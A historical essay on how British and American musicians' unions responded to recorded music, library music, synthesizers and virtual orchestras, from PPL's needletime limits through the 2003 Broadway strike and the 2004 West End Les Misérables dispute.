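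The correction did not help PPL much because ministers objected to the monopoly itself. In November 1987 a committee chaired by the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, had already agreed in principle to stop record companies from negotiating broadcasting fees collectively. Douglas Hurd, the Home Secretary, complained that PPL rationed music "by quantity as well as by price". But Lord Young, the trade secretary, argued that breaking up a company without an impartial finding against it would look "arbitrary and dictatorial", and that small labels could not afford to enforce their rights alone. The others reluctantly agreed to an inquiry by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the government's competition watchdog. The inquiry's terms of reference, printed in Hansard (1988), covered collective licensing and the limits on hours.

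The Commission reported in December 1988 that collective licensing was the best system available, so PPL survived. But the Commission recommended ending needletime and PPL's rule that larger discotheques must employ musicians. The government accepted both recommendations the same day (Hansard, 1988). By then, PPL and the commercial stations had agreed to drop the limits for a trial period. A year later, PPL had abandoned both practices, and ministers announced a new kind of licence that would prevent it from reimposing the limits. A station that could not agree terms with PPL could play the records anyway, and a tribunal would set the price (Hansard, 1989).

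The record companies kept their fees and lost only the power to refuse a broadcaster more hours of records. The MU had been relying on that power, so threatening PPL became pointless. Dennis Scard, who led the union in the 1990s, said its influence "went right down the pan".

The Commission also recommended that PPL pay performers directly. It did not criticize how the MU had spent the money, but the union lost this income. The union then persuaded the government to let it distribute the payments that had built up since 1989, and it paid out nearly £12 million between 1994 and 1996. Often it had no record of who had played at a session, and several musicians would claim the same part on a 1960s hit. Members sued the union for access to its accounts, and Scard lost his post in 2000 to an opponent who had campaigned on the issue.

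### Was the union merely obstructive?

In *Needle Time*, Witts (2012) writes from the viewpoint of BBC managers who were trying to stay on good terms with the union while giving listeners the records they wanted. He calls Hardie Ratcliffe, the MU's general secretary from 1948 to 1971, "dogmatic" and accuses him of "Luddite gripes". In his view, the 1990 reform freed the BBC from half a century of constraint.

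Cloonan replies that for most of that time the BBC did not want to be free of the limits. Until at least the mid-1960s, its officials generally agreed with the union that radio music should be live where possible. In October 1967, soon after Radio 1 launched, the BBC's director of radio wrote to the MU that excessive use of records was harmful to the profession "and must be resisted". The companies that owned PPL also accepted limits for decades. Cloonan sees the MU as doing what unions normally do in seeking work for its members and a fair share of what their work earns.

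Cloonan adds that needletime had an unplanned benefit. Because it limited the airtime the BBC could give to records, the BBC brought bands into its studios to record new performances. Cloonan suggests in his shorter essay, *Getting the Needle*, that without needletime there might have been no Beatles recordings for the BBC and no sessions for the disc jockey John Peel. Even Witts considers these sessions among the most valuable things the BBC did for popular music.

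Witts is right that the system served listeners badly, since many who wanted to hear the Beatles heard a dance orchestra instead. Cloonan's account of why the system lasted is more convincing, but he has less evidence that it created many jobs. Much of that evidence comes from interviews with former union officials who had helped run the system, and he acknowledges that little research supported the link between airplay and unemployment. The BBC's preference for live music also makes it hard to tell how many musicians it would have hired without the union. The clearest gains are those the BBC conceded in negotiations, such as the training orchestra and the guaranteed spending.

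Those gains went mainly to orchestral players and London session musicians. A young band in 1967 wanted the BBC to play its record, but the union was fighting to keep most records off the air. The MU also restricted the work of people it did not represent, because the limits applied to PPL's records whether or not union members had played on them. Cloonan concedes that until well into the 1960s the union was often "intransigent, obstructive and almost entirely self-interested".

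### The embargo on library music

A television producer who needs thirty seconds of suspenseful music can commission a composer and hire an orchestra, or pay a publisher a small fee for an existing track. Publishers commissioned these library records without knowing who would use them, and did not sell them to the public. One recording could serve any number of programmes for years.

The MU disliked library music for this reason. Roy (2023), in *Under suspicion*, traces its policy through the union's archive. In the 1950s members could work for certain library publishers, but only on recordings made for a single purpose specified in the contract, and they could not record incomplete pieces. Library publishers needed short fragments that their customers could use in any way they liked, so the rules practically barred members from recording library music.

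In November 1962 the union cancelled its agreements with the publishers. It was particularly worried about the BBC, where comedies such as *Hancock's Half Hour* combined a specially recorded signature tune with library music that union members could have been paid to play. In October 1965 the union announced a total embargo on library music. Composers who had their work recorded on the continent were also breaking the embargo. The union could fine offenders, suspend them for a year or expel them.

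Ratcliffe, who publicly predicted that year that the music profession would become extinct, thought members who took television work were short-sighted. The union did allow commercial television companies to build their own music libraries under certain conditions, since they also employed musicians for broadcasts. The Standard Music Library, which London Weekend Television and a publisher launched in 1968, had less difficulty recording in London than the traditional publishers did.

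The traditional publishers went abroad to record. In August 1965 the *Daily Mail* reported that German musicians in Stuttgart had recorded the music for the BBC's television news, and that themes for popular drama serials came from Paris and Amsterdam. Other sessions took place in Cologne, Munich and Brussels. Continental musicians recorded many of the albums in the best-known British series, published by KPM.

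Some of this work would have left London anyway. Boosey & Hawkes and other publishers were already recording abroad in the 1950s, partly to avoid the union's earlier rules and partly because it was cheaper. Boosey & Hawkes's managing director called British musicians' fees "monstrously exaggerated". The embargo also forced out the sessions that publishers would have been willing to pay for in London.

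### Secret sessions in London

Library recording also continued in London, against the union's rules. Don Smith, the union official in charge of session work, visited studios without warning, and musicians called him "Dr. Death". The composer Alan Hawkshaw remembered secret sessions in KPM's basement, where the players would make up an excuse if Smith walked in.

The union depended on members to report one another, and they rarely did. In October 1968, however, a string player named J. Glazier wrote to the union about a session at Chappell's studio in New Bond Street. In three hours, about 28 musicians had recorded some twelve minutes of music in short untitled sequences labelled with letters. This sounded very much like library music. The union investigated and found that the orchestra had been recording the soundtrack to a science-fiction comedy called *Zeta One*.

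The conductor, Johnny Hawksworth, really was making library music, and his work appeared on at least five library albums that year. After the inquiry he rang the union at least twice to announce his next sessions at Chappell's and invited officials to come and check. Roy thinks Hawksworth was using his film work as cover.

### Why the publishers could leave and the BBC could not

Needletime restricted the playing of records in Britain, so the BBC needed PPL's permission to broadcast a record even if the musicians had made it in New York or Berlin. Some records outside PPL's catalogue were exempt, but popular ones generally were not. The embargo tried to control where music was recorded, but a library publisher could avoid it by recording in Cologne and bringing the tape home. No British law stopped a television producer from using that tape.

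The MU would have needed musicians' unions across Europe to refuse the work as well. John Morton, who succeeded Ratcliffe in 1971, asked the International Federation of Musicians for help and became its president in 1973. That year the federation's congress warned of the "great dangers" of library music, but it let each union choose whether to abstain from recording it or regulate it by agreement. The AFM had faced the same problem in the 1950s, when its charge on filmed television programmes sent recording work abroad.

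The union also had no equivalent of PPL to work with. PPL was willing to ration records because its owners feared a strike and, at first, thought airplay hurt their sales. Library publishers made money only when people used their recordings, so they had no reason to accept limits on that use. They could also survive a strike by British musicians, since they were already recording elsewhere.

Needletime let session players make as many records as they liked and brought some of them extra work at the BBC, while the embargo required them to turn down paid work that foreign musicians were happy to accept. Breaches of the embargo were also easier to hide. The BBC could not easily conceal how many hours of records it broadcast nationally, but 28 musicians could keep a recording session in a basement secret if none of them had much reason to report it.

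### The agreement of 1978

All the libraries were based in London, so the London members lost work. Some of them signed a petition in May 1971 calling for new agreements with the publishers. They wanted the union to consider whether library music might create more sessions than it replaced, and whether publishers or broadcasters might accept limits on its use. Basil Tschaikov, who chaired their branch, said members had lost substantial sums through loyalty to the policy. In 1975 the union's national executive replied that library recording would not have earned anyone a fortune.

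Talks in 1971 and 1972 failed because the union would allow its members to make library music only if it could restrict what happened to the recordings. In June 1975, the union agreed to let ATV Music, part of a commercial television company, record a library in London. John Patrick, ATV's head of music, also chaired the union's national executive, which may help explain the exception.

ATV agreed that its customers could not use the recordings in cinema films, as the main music in advertisements, or in place of live musicians in theatres. But it could license them to other companies, and in January 1976 members of the London branch voted 85 to 1 to ask for the same deal for other publishers. They also wanted the union to ask broadcasters to choose only library music that its members had recorded. This request resembled needletime more than the embargo did, because it dealt with the use of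 recordings and gave British players a reason to make them.

In 1977 ATV Music hired Robin Phillips, who had run KPM's library for over a decade. He brought most of his team, started a library called Bruton Music, and used ATV's agreement as a precedent in talks with the union. KPM and a third company, Themes International, joined him. All three signed on 1 July 1978, and by the autumn ten companies had agreements for a trial year.

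A musician would earn £35 for a three-hour session, which could produce up to 20 minutes of music. At that rate, an orchestra of 28 cost a publisher £980 in players' fees, or £49 per minute if the session produced the full 20 minutes allowed. Overtime cost £4.50 per player per quarter-hour, about one and a half times the basic rate. KPM's managing director expected the quality of the recordings to improve.

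London musicians could now record library music openly, but there was soon less of this work for orchestras. Composers were turning to synthesizers and home studios, where they could produce a finished track without hiring anyone.

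## Restrictions on synthesizers, 1969 to 1985

A library music publisher that took its recording sessions to Cologne still needed an orchestra, whereas a synthesizer let one person produce some of the same sounds alone. Unions found synthesizers awkward to oppose because the person playing one was usually a musician, and often a union member. Around 1969, the AFM temporarily kept one model out of commercial work. In Britain, a branch of the MU called for a ban in 1982, and journalists still wrongly report that the whole union adopted it.

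### What the instruments could do

Robert Moog, an engineer in upstate New York, built his first synthesizer in 1964. It made sound from electrical circuits, without strings, reeds or recordings. Oscillators produced a raw tone, filters removed some of its frequencies, and another circuit controlled how quickly each note began and died away. Each circuit responded to voltage, so a keyboard could set the pitch by sending a higher or lower voltage to an oscillator. The player reconnected the circuits with cables to get a new sound.

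Pinch and Trocco (1998), in *The Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer*, explain that cheap transistors made synthesizers affordable. Moog told them that thirty transistors cost $1,000 in 1957, but by 1964 he could buy one for 25 cents. His complete systems still cost around $10,000 in 1967.

The early Moog played only one note at a time. In March 1969 TIME described how Wendy Carlos had used one to make *Switched-On Bach*, an album that sold nearly 150,000 copies in four months. Carlos taped each line of the music separately and combined the tapes. One person could therefore do the work of a small ensemble, but only slowly. This mattered less in advertising, where a producer might need only a few seconds of music. A Moog had already produced the theme that introduced CBS's colour programmes and a fanfare for Westinghouse's television commercials, work that might otherwise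 have gone to brass players.

The Mellotron, which a British firm launched in 1963, played tape recordings of real instruments. Each key pressed its own strip of tape against a playback head, and the note lasted seven or eight seconds before the tape ran out. *The Rime Of The Ancient Sampler* (Etheridge, 1993) describes an early model with two keyboards. The right hand could play chords on recorded violins or saxophones, while the left started complete rhythm and accompaniment parts in various styles. The Mellotron could take work from studio string players and small dance bands.

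A drum machine repeats a rhythm its user has chosen or programmed. It mainly threatened session drummers, especially on pop records and advertisements that needed little more than a steady beat.

### The AFM's restriction on the Moog

Moog had found about 150 customers by March 1969, mostly universities and music schools. *Switched-On Bach* then convinced the music business that a synthesizer could make money. Walter Sear, a tuba player in Broadway shows and Moog's salesman in New York, sold 40 of the large systems to the city's commercial music producers that year. Moog's West Coast representative sold even more, so together they sold more than 80, many of them to the people who hired session players.

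The AFM negotiated a restriction that for a time barred the Moog from commercial work in the United States. The union was better able to control synthesizers then than it ever would be again, because universities and record companies owned most of the Moogs. Musicians owned only 28 in 1970. The union could therefore bargain with employers who owned the machine and needed union members for other work, much as it had done over mechanical instruments in cinemas. A producer who had no contract with the AFM could presumably keep using the Moog.

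Robert Moog thought the union had misunderstood his instrument. In a 1974 interview he said the union had imagined that anyone could "push a button that said 'Jascha Heifetz'" and hear a great violinist. He was right that the Moog took skill. One early synthesizer band, Mother Mallard, needed so long to reconnect its equipment between pieces that it showed the audience cartoons. But the union had reason to worry even if every synthesizer player was an expert, because if one expert could replace four horn players, three fewer people would have work.

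The unions also disagreed about whether a synthesizer was a musical instrument. A member of Mother Mallard told Pinch and Trocco that when Moog brought one to the television programme *Today*, the electricians' union and the musicians' union argued over who should switch it on and operate it. The AFM had demanded since 1912 that union members operate any machine that replaced players. Applying that rule to the synthesizer would secure one job, but it would also imply that playing one was proper work for a musician, so the union would find it hard to forbid.

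Within about a year the restriction had lost much of its purpose. Record companies became disillusioned with the many imitations of *Switched-On Bach*, the market for large synthesizers collapsed in 1970, and Moog had to sell his business the next year. Those disappointing records probably protected session players in the early 1970s more than the AFM's contract did. Meanwhile, Moog's company had introduced the Minimoog, a portable synthesizer that needed no cables between its circuits and that a musician could buy and take to a concert.

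The AFM's journal carried advertisements for electronic instruments that could imitate several others. One in International Musician (1969) offered members a "super group" in a single keyboard, with the sounds of pianos, harpsichords, guitars and an organ. Another, in International Musician (1970), promoted an organ with an electric piano, a harpsichord and a "built-in Synthesizer". In International Musician (1971), the maker of the first keyboard warned readers that their competition was "getting tougher day-by-day" and said they needed an edge. Such an edge might let a trio win a job from a quintet, whose players probably also belonged to the AFM.

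### The MU and the Mellotron

The MU's first dispute over an imitative keyboard was about the Mellotron. Reid (2002), in *Mellotron MkVI*, mentions a "long-running battle" between the union and the manufacturer. Etheridge says the union tried to have the instrument banned in the 1970s, while MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* dates the attempt to the 1960s and attributes it to the Mellotron's string sounds. The dispute may well have spanned both decades. The manufacturer had at first advertised to fans of old-time and Latin dancing, and it supplied Mellotrons to clubs and theatres, where many MU members earned their living.

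The Mellotron was closer to canned music than the Moog was, because it played tapes recorded by well-known musicians. Eric Robinson, a bandleader who backed the company, helped with the recordings. The musicians played each note once, and every owner could then use it indefinitely. The MU could have told members to record no more tapes, as it did from 1965 with library music. But the company already had its master tapes and could copy them for each new instrument it sold.

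The union's opposition had little visible effect. Bands played Mellotrons on BBC television, and the BBC bought five to provide sound effects for radio plays. Reid's production figures add up to about 2,500 instruments by 1986, most of them a lighter model introduced in 1970. The Mellotron's popularity collapsed in 1976, when cheap string keyboards and the first synthesizers that could play chords made an orchestral sound easier to get, and punk bands did not want that sound.

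### The London motion of 1982

By 1982 many synthesizers could play chords, and many could store sounds and recall them instantly. The early Moog could do neither, which had helped keep it mostly in the studio. One Two Testing's *Synth Special* (1982), an issue of a British magazine for musicians, reviewed 24 keyboards, from a tiny Casio to professional instruments such as the Prophet Five, which could play five notes at once and store 120 sounds. Several others specialized in strings or brass. A keyboard player could now stand in for an orchestral section on stage, without hours of taping.

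The American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982 with several synthesizer players. He had used an orchestra on his previous tour, according to *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (Duxson, 2022). On 23 May the MU's Central London Branch responded with a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and all other electronic equipment "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". MusicRadar takes this wording from a history of the period by the journalist Dylan Jones, who writes that members were particularly worried about West End theatres, where they imagined "technicians" filling the orchestra pits.

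The motion covered far more than the instruments that had replaced Manilow's orchestra. Read literally, it would have applied to electronic organs and pianos, which musicians had used for years. It also made no exception for uses that put nobody out of work, so a teenager who played a cheap string keyboard in a pop group would have broken the rule along with a producer who dismissed thirty violinists.

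Supporters of the motion also said that music was "being threatened as an artform", according to Q107's *Ongoing History Daily*. The AFM had said much the same about recorded film scores in its robot advertisements. But in 1929 the union was defending musicians against theatre owners, and this time many of those accused of damaging the art were musicians themselves.

Some synthesizer players briefly formed their own organization, the Union of Sound Synthesists, and the *New Musical Express* called the MU "loonies". In November 1983 The Christian Science Monitor's *Synthesizers* reported from an American conference that serious synthesizer players deplored being called "technicians". They stressed creativity and said that the technology meant nothing in the hands of an inept musician.

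A branch's motion was not national policy. London members already knew this from the dispute over library music, when the national executive kept its embargo for seven years after they petitioned for new agreements. In November 1982 the executive passed its own resolution on synthesizers, which Duxson calls "much more nuanced" than the branch's motion. MusicRadar describes it as a ban, but also says a ban was never actual MU policy.

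Duxson's description is more plausible. Cloonan says that opposition to the synthesizer was discussed at one branch meeting and never became official policy. He was correcting Witts, a scholar of the MU's dealings with the BBC, who had written that the union opposed the synthesizer in the early 1980s. If Witts could mistake the branch's position for the union's, it is not surprising that journalists did too.

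### Did a ban last until 1997?

Retellings have exaggerated the story. Far Out's *Why did the Musicians Union outlaw synthesisers in 1982?* attributes the motion to the union as a whole. Four Four's *On this day in 1982 the music industry tried to ban synthesisers* (2026) says "delegates" voted for it, which suggests a national conference rather than a branch meeting. MusicRadar adds that the ban stayed in place until 1997. Duxson says the union lifted its ban in the late 1990s, despite having explained that it was never official policy. The motion passed on Robert Moog's birthday, which gives music websites a reason to repeat the story every May.

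If the MU had wanted to enforce a ban, it could have pressed the BBC to keep synthesizer groups off *Top of the Pops*, the BBC's weekly chart show. The union's agreements with broadcasters meant that musicians generally had to join before they could appear on the show. But synthesizer groups went on appearing throughout the 1980s, and MusicRadar could not find any reports of the union stopping anyone from using a synthesizer.

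The union also openly represented people who played these instruments. In One Two Testing's *Overtones* (1985), John Morton, the MU's general secretary, said that the union's session members included synthesizer players and operators of the LinnDrum, a popular drum machine. In a 1992 recruitment leaflet held in the University of Stirling Archives (2020), the union promised that it could "help you break out of your bedroom". The leaflet was apparently aimed at people making music at home, many of whom would have been using electronic equipment by then, so the union probably no longer banned synthesizers.

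The 1997 date may come from the union's separate decision to admit DJs, which MusicRadar places in that year. Cloonan's *Putting the UK Musicians' Union into context* lists DJs among several groups whose eligibility the union repeatedly had to consider. The admission of DJs would be easy to confuse with the end of a ban on their equipment.

The real motion is still evidence that some London musicians, having seen a star replace an orchestra with a few keyboards, feared West End producers might do the same. The union could not have enforced the remedy their branch proposed without acting against other members.

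### Morton's policy in 1985

Morton, a former professional pianist, told One Two Testing that complaints about synthesizers did not amount to a policy. If Frank Sinatra played the Albert Hall with three synthesizers, he said, the union would immediately hear from the musicians who had played for him last time. Morton judged an engagement by the amount of work in it: "that job's worth 10 people, 10 people ought to be working on it."

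He applied the test differently depending on who was using the instrument and why.

| Use | Morton's position |
|---|---|
| A group plays synthesizers in its own music | Legitimate |
| Someone creates a string quartet on a Fairlight, an expensive computer instrument | He had never heard an objection |
| A commercial arranger hires two string players and a synthesizer player to avoid paying a full section | The union might object if the intention was clear |
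| A club or single-venue ice show uses taped music | The union accepted this in practice |
| A large touring ice show uses taped music | The union wanted live music, or a mixture of live and recorded |

This policy was much more practical than the London motion. Most four-piece groups with a synthesizer had never employed a string section, so they had not dismissed any violinists. But Manilow had employed an orchestra, so the union could compare the number of jobs before and after. The policy let members use synthesizers but gave the union grounds to object when an employer used one to cut a known number of jobs.

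The distinction was also vague. Employers could dispute whether a job needed ten people, especially if a composer had written the music for three synthesizers from the start. An arranger could say he preferred the sound of a smaller string section. The magazine's interviewer noticed that nobody seemed to have written the distinction down and thought Morton sounded like "a man making policy on his feet". The distinction worked better where a contract already set the number of players, as theatre staffing rules did.

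Opinion on drum machines was still divided, even within the national executive. Morton seemed to expect drummers to become programmers, but he said the union had a responsibility to look after the people affected in the meantime.

For recordings, Morton was relying partly on taste. He thought some people would always insist on the sound of real strings. That was reasonable in 1985, when imitations were often poor, but engineers were working hard to improve them. In 1998, Pinch and Trocco judged that synthesizers had become indistinguishable from conventional instruments for most purposes.

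While real players still sounded better than machines, this advantage did not protect them all equally. In 1987 the record producer Arif Mardin told Sound On Sound that machines had eliminated "some marginal musicians" who played badly and wasted expensive studio time. He did not consider technology a big threat to live musicians. He did not mention competent players whose parts producers no longer thought worth the fee. His remark suggests that producers who still wanted real strings would call the best players first.

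### Two ice shows

The MU took a harder line when Robin Cousins, the 1980 Olympic figure skating champion, planned a touring ice show with taped music. The union told him he had to use an orchestra. He refused, and the show did not go ahead.

Jayne Torvill and Christopher Dean, the 1984 Olympic ice dance champions, had already agreed with the union that they could use a tape in a similar production if musicians recorded it specially for the show. Live players still lost the chance of an orchestral job on the tour, but some musicians got work recording the tape. Producers who used existing records did not have to hire any musicians.

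Cousins apparently didn't realize that using his tape, which was copied from commercial records, would have infringed copyright. Morton said that the union would probably have settled for a new recording, as Torvill and Dean had agreed to make, plus a band in the interval or at the beginning or end of the show. By his account, the two sides were arguing over fairly modest terms, although the press reported the affair as the union shutting down a show. The result was still worse for musicians than the earlier deal, because they got neither orchestra jobs nor a recording session.

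### Why members' own instruments were harder to restrict

The union could cite the copyright problem in the Cousins dispute, but it could not have used that argument against a synthesizer player. A record company could stop someone from playing its recording of a trumpet in public, but nobody owned the sound of a trumpet. No equivalent of PPL licensed string and brass sounds by the hour. To limit synthesizers, the MU would have had to bargain with each employer or discipline its own members.

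Disciplining members for playing synthesizers would have been unpopular. Most AFM members gave up nothing during the recording ban of 1942 because they never made records. Under a ban on synthesizers, members who owned them would have lost the money they had spent on equipment and the jobs they used it for. That group was growing quickly. Pinch and Trocco report that by 1990 synthesizers were a three-billion-dollar-a-year business in the United States alone.

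The MU had decided after the Second World War to recruit anyone who earned money from playing music. Cloonan gives its membership as 34,504 in 1974 and 37,637 in 1984, so synthesizers did not cause the kind of collapse in membership that sound film had. The totals are a poor measure of how much work string or brass players had, because a keyboard player who took some of that work could also join. Morton defended open membership by arguing that keeping people out would not help existing members. Open membership also meant that any rule against synthesizers would divide the members who had to enforce it.

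A union could not easily define what to restrict. A rule against imitation would cover an old electric organ but allow a synthesizer that made a new sound, even if a producer used that sound in place of an orchestra. The same keyboard could imitate instruments and make new sounds within one song. Records had been much simpler to regulate because the BBC could count the hours it spent playing them.

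Violations were also hard to detect. The MU had already struggled to police secret library sessions with whole orchestras. A composer with a synthesizer and a tape recorder could make a similar track alone at home, with no session for an official to visit and no other players to report it.

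## Minimum orchestra sizes on Broadway and the virtual orchestra

Morton thought that a job worth ten players should employ ten, but he had to argue this with one employer at a time. On Broadway, the contract of Local 802, the AFM's New York branch, set a minimum number of players for each theatre. In 2003 producers tried to abolish those minimums, and they had software ready to replace the orchestras.

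### A number for each theatre

Allegro's *The History of Broadway Theatre Minimums* (2002) traces the minimums back to 1963, when they depended mainly on seating capacity. A theatre with more than 1,100 seats had to employ at least 25 musicians, and one with 1,000 to 1,100 seats at least 16. By 1972 the two sides were agreeing on a minimum for each theatre. A musical at the Majestic then had to employ at least 26 musicians and one at the Music Box at least nine, regardless of how many the composer wanted.

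In 1975 the musicians went on strike for 25 days over orchestra size, closing all nine musicals then running. They accepted small cuts in several theatres. Under the new contract, producers could use a synthesizer only with permission from the union local's board, which had to agree if no musician would lose work or earnings.

The union traded that veto away in 1987. Producers could now use recorded music and any electronic instrument, including kinds not yet invented, as long as they also employed the minimum number of musicians. In return, they agreed not to bargain over the minimums until September 1993. The union no longer had to judge each new keyboard, but the minimums were now the main protection for pit jobs. When the six years were up, the producers argued that the deal entitled them to lower minimums, and they won some reductions.

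| Theatre (current or recent name) | From 1975 | From 1993 | From 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway | 26 | 26 | 19 |
| Majestic | 26 | 26 | 18 |
| Imperial, Shubert | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| Richard Rodgers | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| Neil Simon | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Nederlander | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Barrymore, Music Box | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Booth | up to 6 | 3 | 3 |

The contract between AFM Local 802 and the Broadway League, which represents producers and theatre owners, allows exceptions to each theatre's minimum (2011). A show without a script, such as a concert, has no minimum. A revival needs only as many players as the original production, if that is fewer than the theatre's minimum. Any other producer who wants a smaller orchestra can claim a "special situation", mainly on artistic grounds, for example because the show recreates a real five-piece band. A panel of two League members, two union members and one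 or three neutral people decides the claim, and either side can take the decision to binding arbitration.

### Paying for unwanted work and paying for none

The Lea Act applied only to broadcasters. Theatres came under the Taft-Hartley Act, which barred unions from making an employer pay for "services which are not performed or not to be performed". The Supreme Court decided how this ban applied to musicians in *National Labor Relations Board v. Gamble Enterprises, Inc* (1953).

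The Palace Theater in Akron, Ohio, employed nine local musicians until about 1940, when it turned to films and occasional touring bands. For the next seven years, the theater paid local musicians the union minimum for not playing whenever a touring band appeared. After the Taft-Hartley Act, the union's Akron local stopped asking for this money and demanded that the theater hire a pit orchestra to play overtures, intermission music and "chasers" while the audience left. The theater did not want one, so the local withheld its consent to touring bands, and two bands failed to appear.

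The Court sided with the union, six to three. A union could not demand pay for standing by, because that was not a service. But the Akron players had offered to do real work, and the law left the theatre and the union to negotiate over that offer. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that the theatre had to accept or go out of business, since the AFM controlled the supply of performers. He thought that under the ruling the law would apply only to people "without sufficient imagination to invent some 'work.'" He was right about the theatre's weak position, but his approach would have required judges to decide how much music a theatre needed.

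By this reasoning, a union can insist on 26 players when a producer wants ten, as long as all 26 play. It was harder to defend "walkers", musicians whom producers paid to meet the minimum but did not use. The union could say that walkers had offered to play, but the practice made good publicity for the producers. *Broadway Musicians Take a Stand* (Elsila, 2003) calls a ban on walkers in that year's contract "a major coup" for the union.

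The ban seems to have been narrower than that suggests. The 2011 contract required producers to hire musicians who actually played if they had asked for a smaller orchestra and been refused. If a pit was too small, the producer might still have to pay an agreed number of "understudies", unless at least 80 percent of the minimum were playing. Playbill's *Broadway's Here Lies Love Plans to Perform Without Live Pit Musicians* still listed hiring non-playing members as an option in 2023, though producers more often sought an exemption.

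### Four days in March 2003

On 4 February 2003, with the contract about to expire, the producers proposed eliminating minimums. They then offered seven players for the large theatres, and later 14 and 15, according to Playbill's *Broadway Musicians Union Rank and File Approve New Pact*. The union wanted at least 24.

The producers planned to keep their shows open during a strike by using virtual orchestras. A virtual orchestra is a computer that holds a show's score and plays it with recorded or synthesized instrument sounds, while an operator adjusts the speed and volume to follow the conductor and singers. AFM Local 802's *Machine vs Musicians* (2003) describes one version as a laptop and a keyboard plugged into the theatre's sound system. Elsila reports that producers spent up to $100,000 per show on the technology. Without the minimums, the 1987 clause would no longer have required producers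 who used such a machine to hire an orchestra as well.

The musicians struck on Friday 7 March. A few hours before the evening performances, the actors and stagehands announced that they would not cross the picket line. Eighteen musicals closed (New Music USA, *Actors and Musicians Shut Down 18 Broadway Musicals*, 2003), and only *Cabaret*, which had a different contract, stayed open. Untapped Cities (2020) counts 325 musicians, 650 actors and 350 stagehands on strike, so about three out of four strikers were not musicians.

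Support from the stagehands' and actors' unions made the virtual orchestras useless. Sound film had raised the pay of projectionists in the stagehands' union, but virtual orchestras offered stagehands no such benefit. The actors' union said its members did not want to perform to a virtual orchestra, and Local 802 shared its $1 million in strike benefits with everyone who stayed out.

The musicians' dependence on other unions also limited what they could hold out for. Mayor Michael Bloomberg called both sides to his official residence on Monday night. By Elsila's account, the mediator implied that he would publicly blame Local 802 if the talks failed, and the union's negotiators expected the public and the other unions to desert them if he did. They settled early on Tuesday 11 March.

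The settlement set minimums of 18 or 19 musicians at the thirteen largest theatres for the next ten years and kept the old minimums for shows already running. Members approved the contract by 394 votes to 160. Elsila counts 93 fewer required positions, but this appears to leave out five small theatres that lost one each, which would bring the total to 98, or about 22 percent of some 450 positions across Broadway. Fewer people than that lost work, because smaller theatres often hired more than their minimum. The settlement preserved 45 positions in the thirteen largest theatres that would have been lost under the producers' offer of a 15-musician minimum.

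### How producers got below the new minimums

The union also made concessions on exceptions to the minimums. Until 2003 the neutral members of the special situations panel were orchestrators and conductors who belonged to the union. According to Allegro's *Special Situations* (2006), producers replaced them. The new panel still unanimously rejected the first request, from *All Shook Up*, to use 15 players at the Palace instead of 18. The League went to arbitration, and the arbitrator overruled the panel out of deference to the orchestrator's "concept". That made exceptions much easier to get, since a producer chooses the orchestrator.

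Some producers counted actors towards the minimum. In 2000, after *Saturday Night Fever* failed to win an exception, its producer gave toy keyboards to six singers to reach the required number, and an arbitrator allowed it. The 2003 contract prohibited this, but only for producers who had applied for an exception and lost. The 2005 revival of *Sweeney Todd* did not apply, and its eight required musicians were all cast members who, unlike the singers with toy keyboards, played the score. The union then negotiated a rule that counted actors towards the minimum only if their playing was integral to the orchestration.

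Allegro lists 15 productions between 2005 and early 2007 that raised one of these issues. Ten had or planned orchestras smaller than their theatre's minimum, a combined shortfall of 43 players. Three of those ten either did not apply for an exception or opened before a ruling. A show can close before a grievance is resolved, as *Hot Feet* did after using 12 players in a theatre that required 19.

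### Sinfonia in New York

The best-known virtual orchestra was Sinfonia, made by Realtime Music Solutions. Its chief executive, Jeff Lazarus, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Robo-music gives musicians the jitters* that its operator had to be a trained musician who read the score and rehearsed with the band. He recommended using it to fill out a small orchestra, with live players on the lead parts. The president of the Theater Musicians Association replied that it was "a machine and not a musical instrument". Both descriptions are fair, but the union was concerned about how many players one operator could replace.

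A few months after the strike, the Opera Company of Brooklyn planned a one-night performance of Mozart's *The Magic Flute* with a virtual orchestra instead of live players. The famous singers Deborah Voigt and Marilyn Horne resigned from the company's board, according to Playbill's *National Labor Relations Board Dismisses Charge Against Musicians Union*. The company then signed a contract with Local 802 that banned the virtual orchestra.

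Realtime complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law. Unions generally may not make an employer boycott another company's products, but they may bargain to keep work that their members already do. The agency dismissed the complaint on that ground in 2004, according to Allegro's *Federal NLRB Rules Against Realtime's Machine* (2004). The opera company had meanwhile tried to withdraw from the contract, but New York State's labor board held it to the ban in 2006.

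Other employers agreed to similar bans, including the Kennedy Center in Washington and the Variety Arts, an Off-Broadway theatre, but the big Broadway houses did not. BroadwayWorld's *Where Did the Big Broadway Bands Go* (2025) says the 2003 settlement brought stronger protections against virtual orchestras, but the union said in its own 2006 review that it neither sought nor won a ban that year. The 2011 contract repeated the 1987 permission almost word for word.

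That contract did require producers to pay synthesizer players extra in concerts and similar shows, which had no minimum orchestra sizes. The premium for each synthesizer player was 150 percent of the minimum wage if the producer hired ten or fewer other musicians, and it fell to 25 percent if the producer hired 31 or more. Even at the top rate, a synthesizer player cost only two and a half times as much as another musician, so a producer who replaced three players with one synthesizer player still saved money.

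### Les Misérables in London

In 2004 the producer Cameron Mackintosh moved *Les Misérables* from the Palace Theatre in London to the smaller Queen's. He planned to cut the orchestra from 22 to about 10 and use Sinfonia for the missing parts. Playbill's *Mackintosh Speaks About Musicians Union Controversy* gives his reasons: the Palace's owners needed to renovate it, no other theatre was available, and the Queen's pit held only ten players.

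The MU's general secretary, John Smith, said his members would resist "at all costs" any system that reduced both employment and quality. There was talk of a strike, and Playbill's *Les Miz Musicians and Cameron Mackintosh Face Off in West End* cites a newspaper report that Mackintosh had threatened to close the show. ArtsJournal's *Virtual Orchestra Wins West End Les Miz Job* reported that the union conceded it could not stop him from using the virtual orchestra. According to Albanach's *Computers Replace Musicians In West End Musical*, The Times put the saving at £5,000 a week for 11 players.

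Lazarus said he liked to think he had created 11 musicians' jobs, because the show might otherwise have closed. That is a generous description of cutting an orchestra by half, though the remaining players did benefit if the show really would have closed. A small pit would have cost the producer more on Broadway, where the 2011 contract required a producer with room for ten players in an 18-player theatre to agree with the union on a number of paid understudies.

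### Cost, sound and artistic freedom

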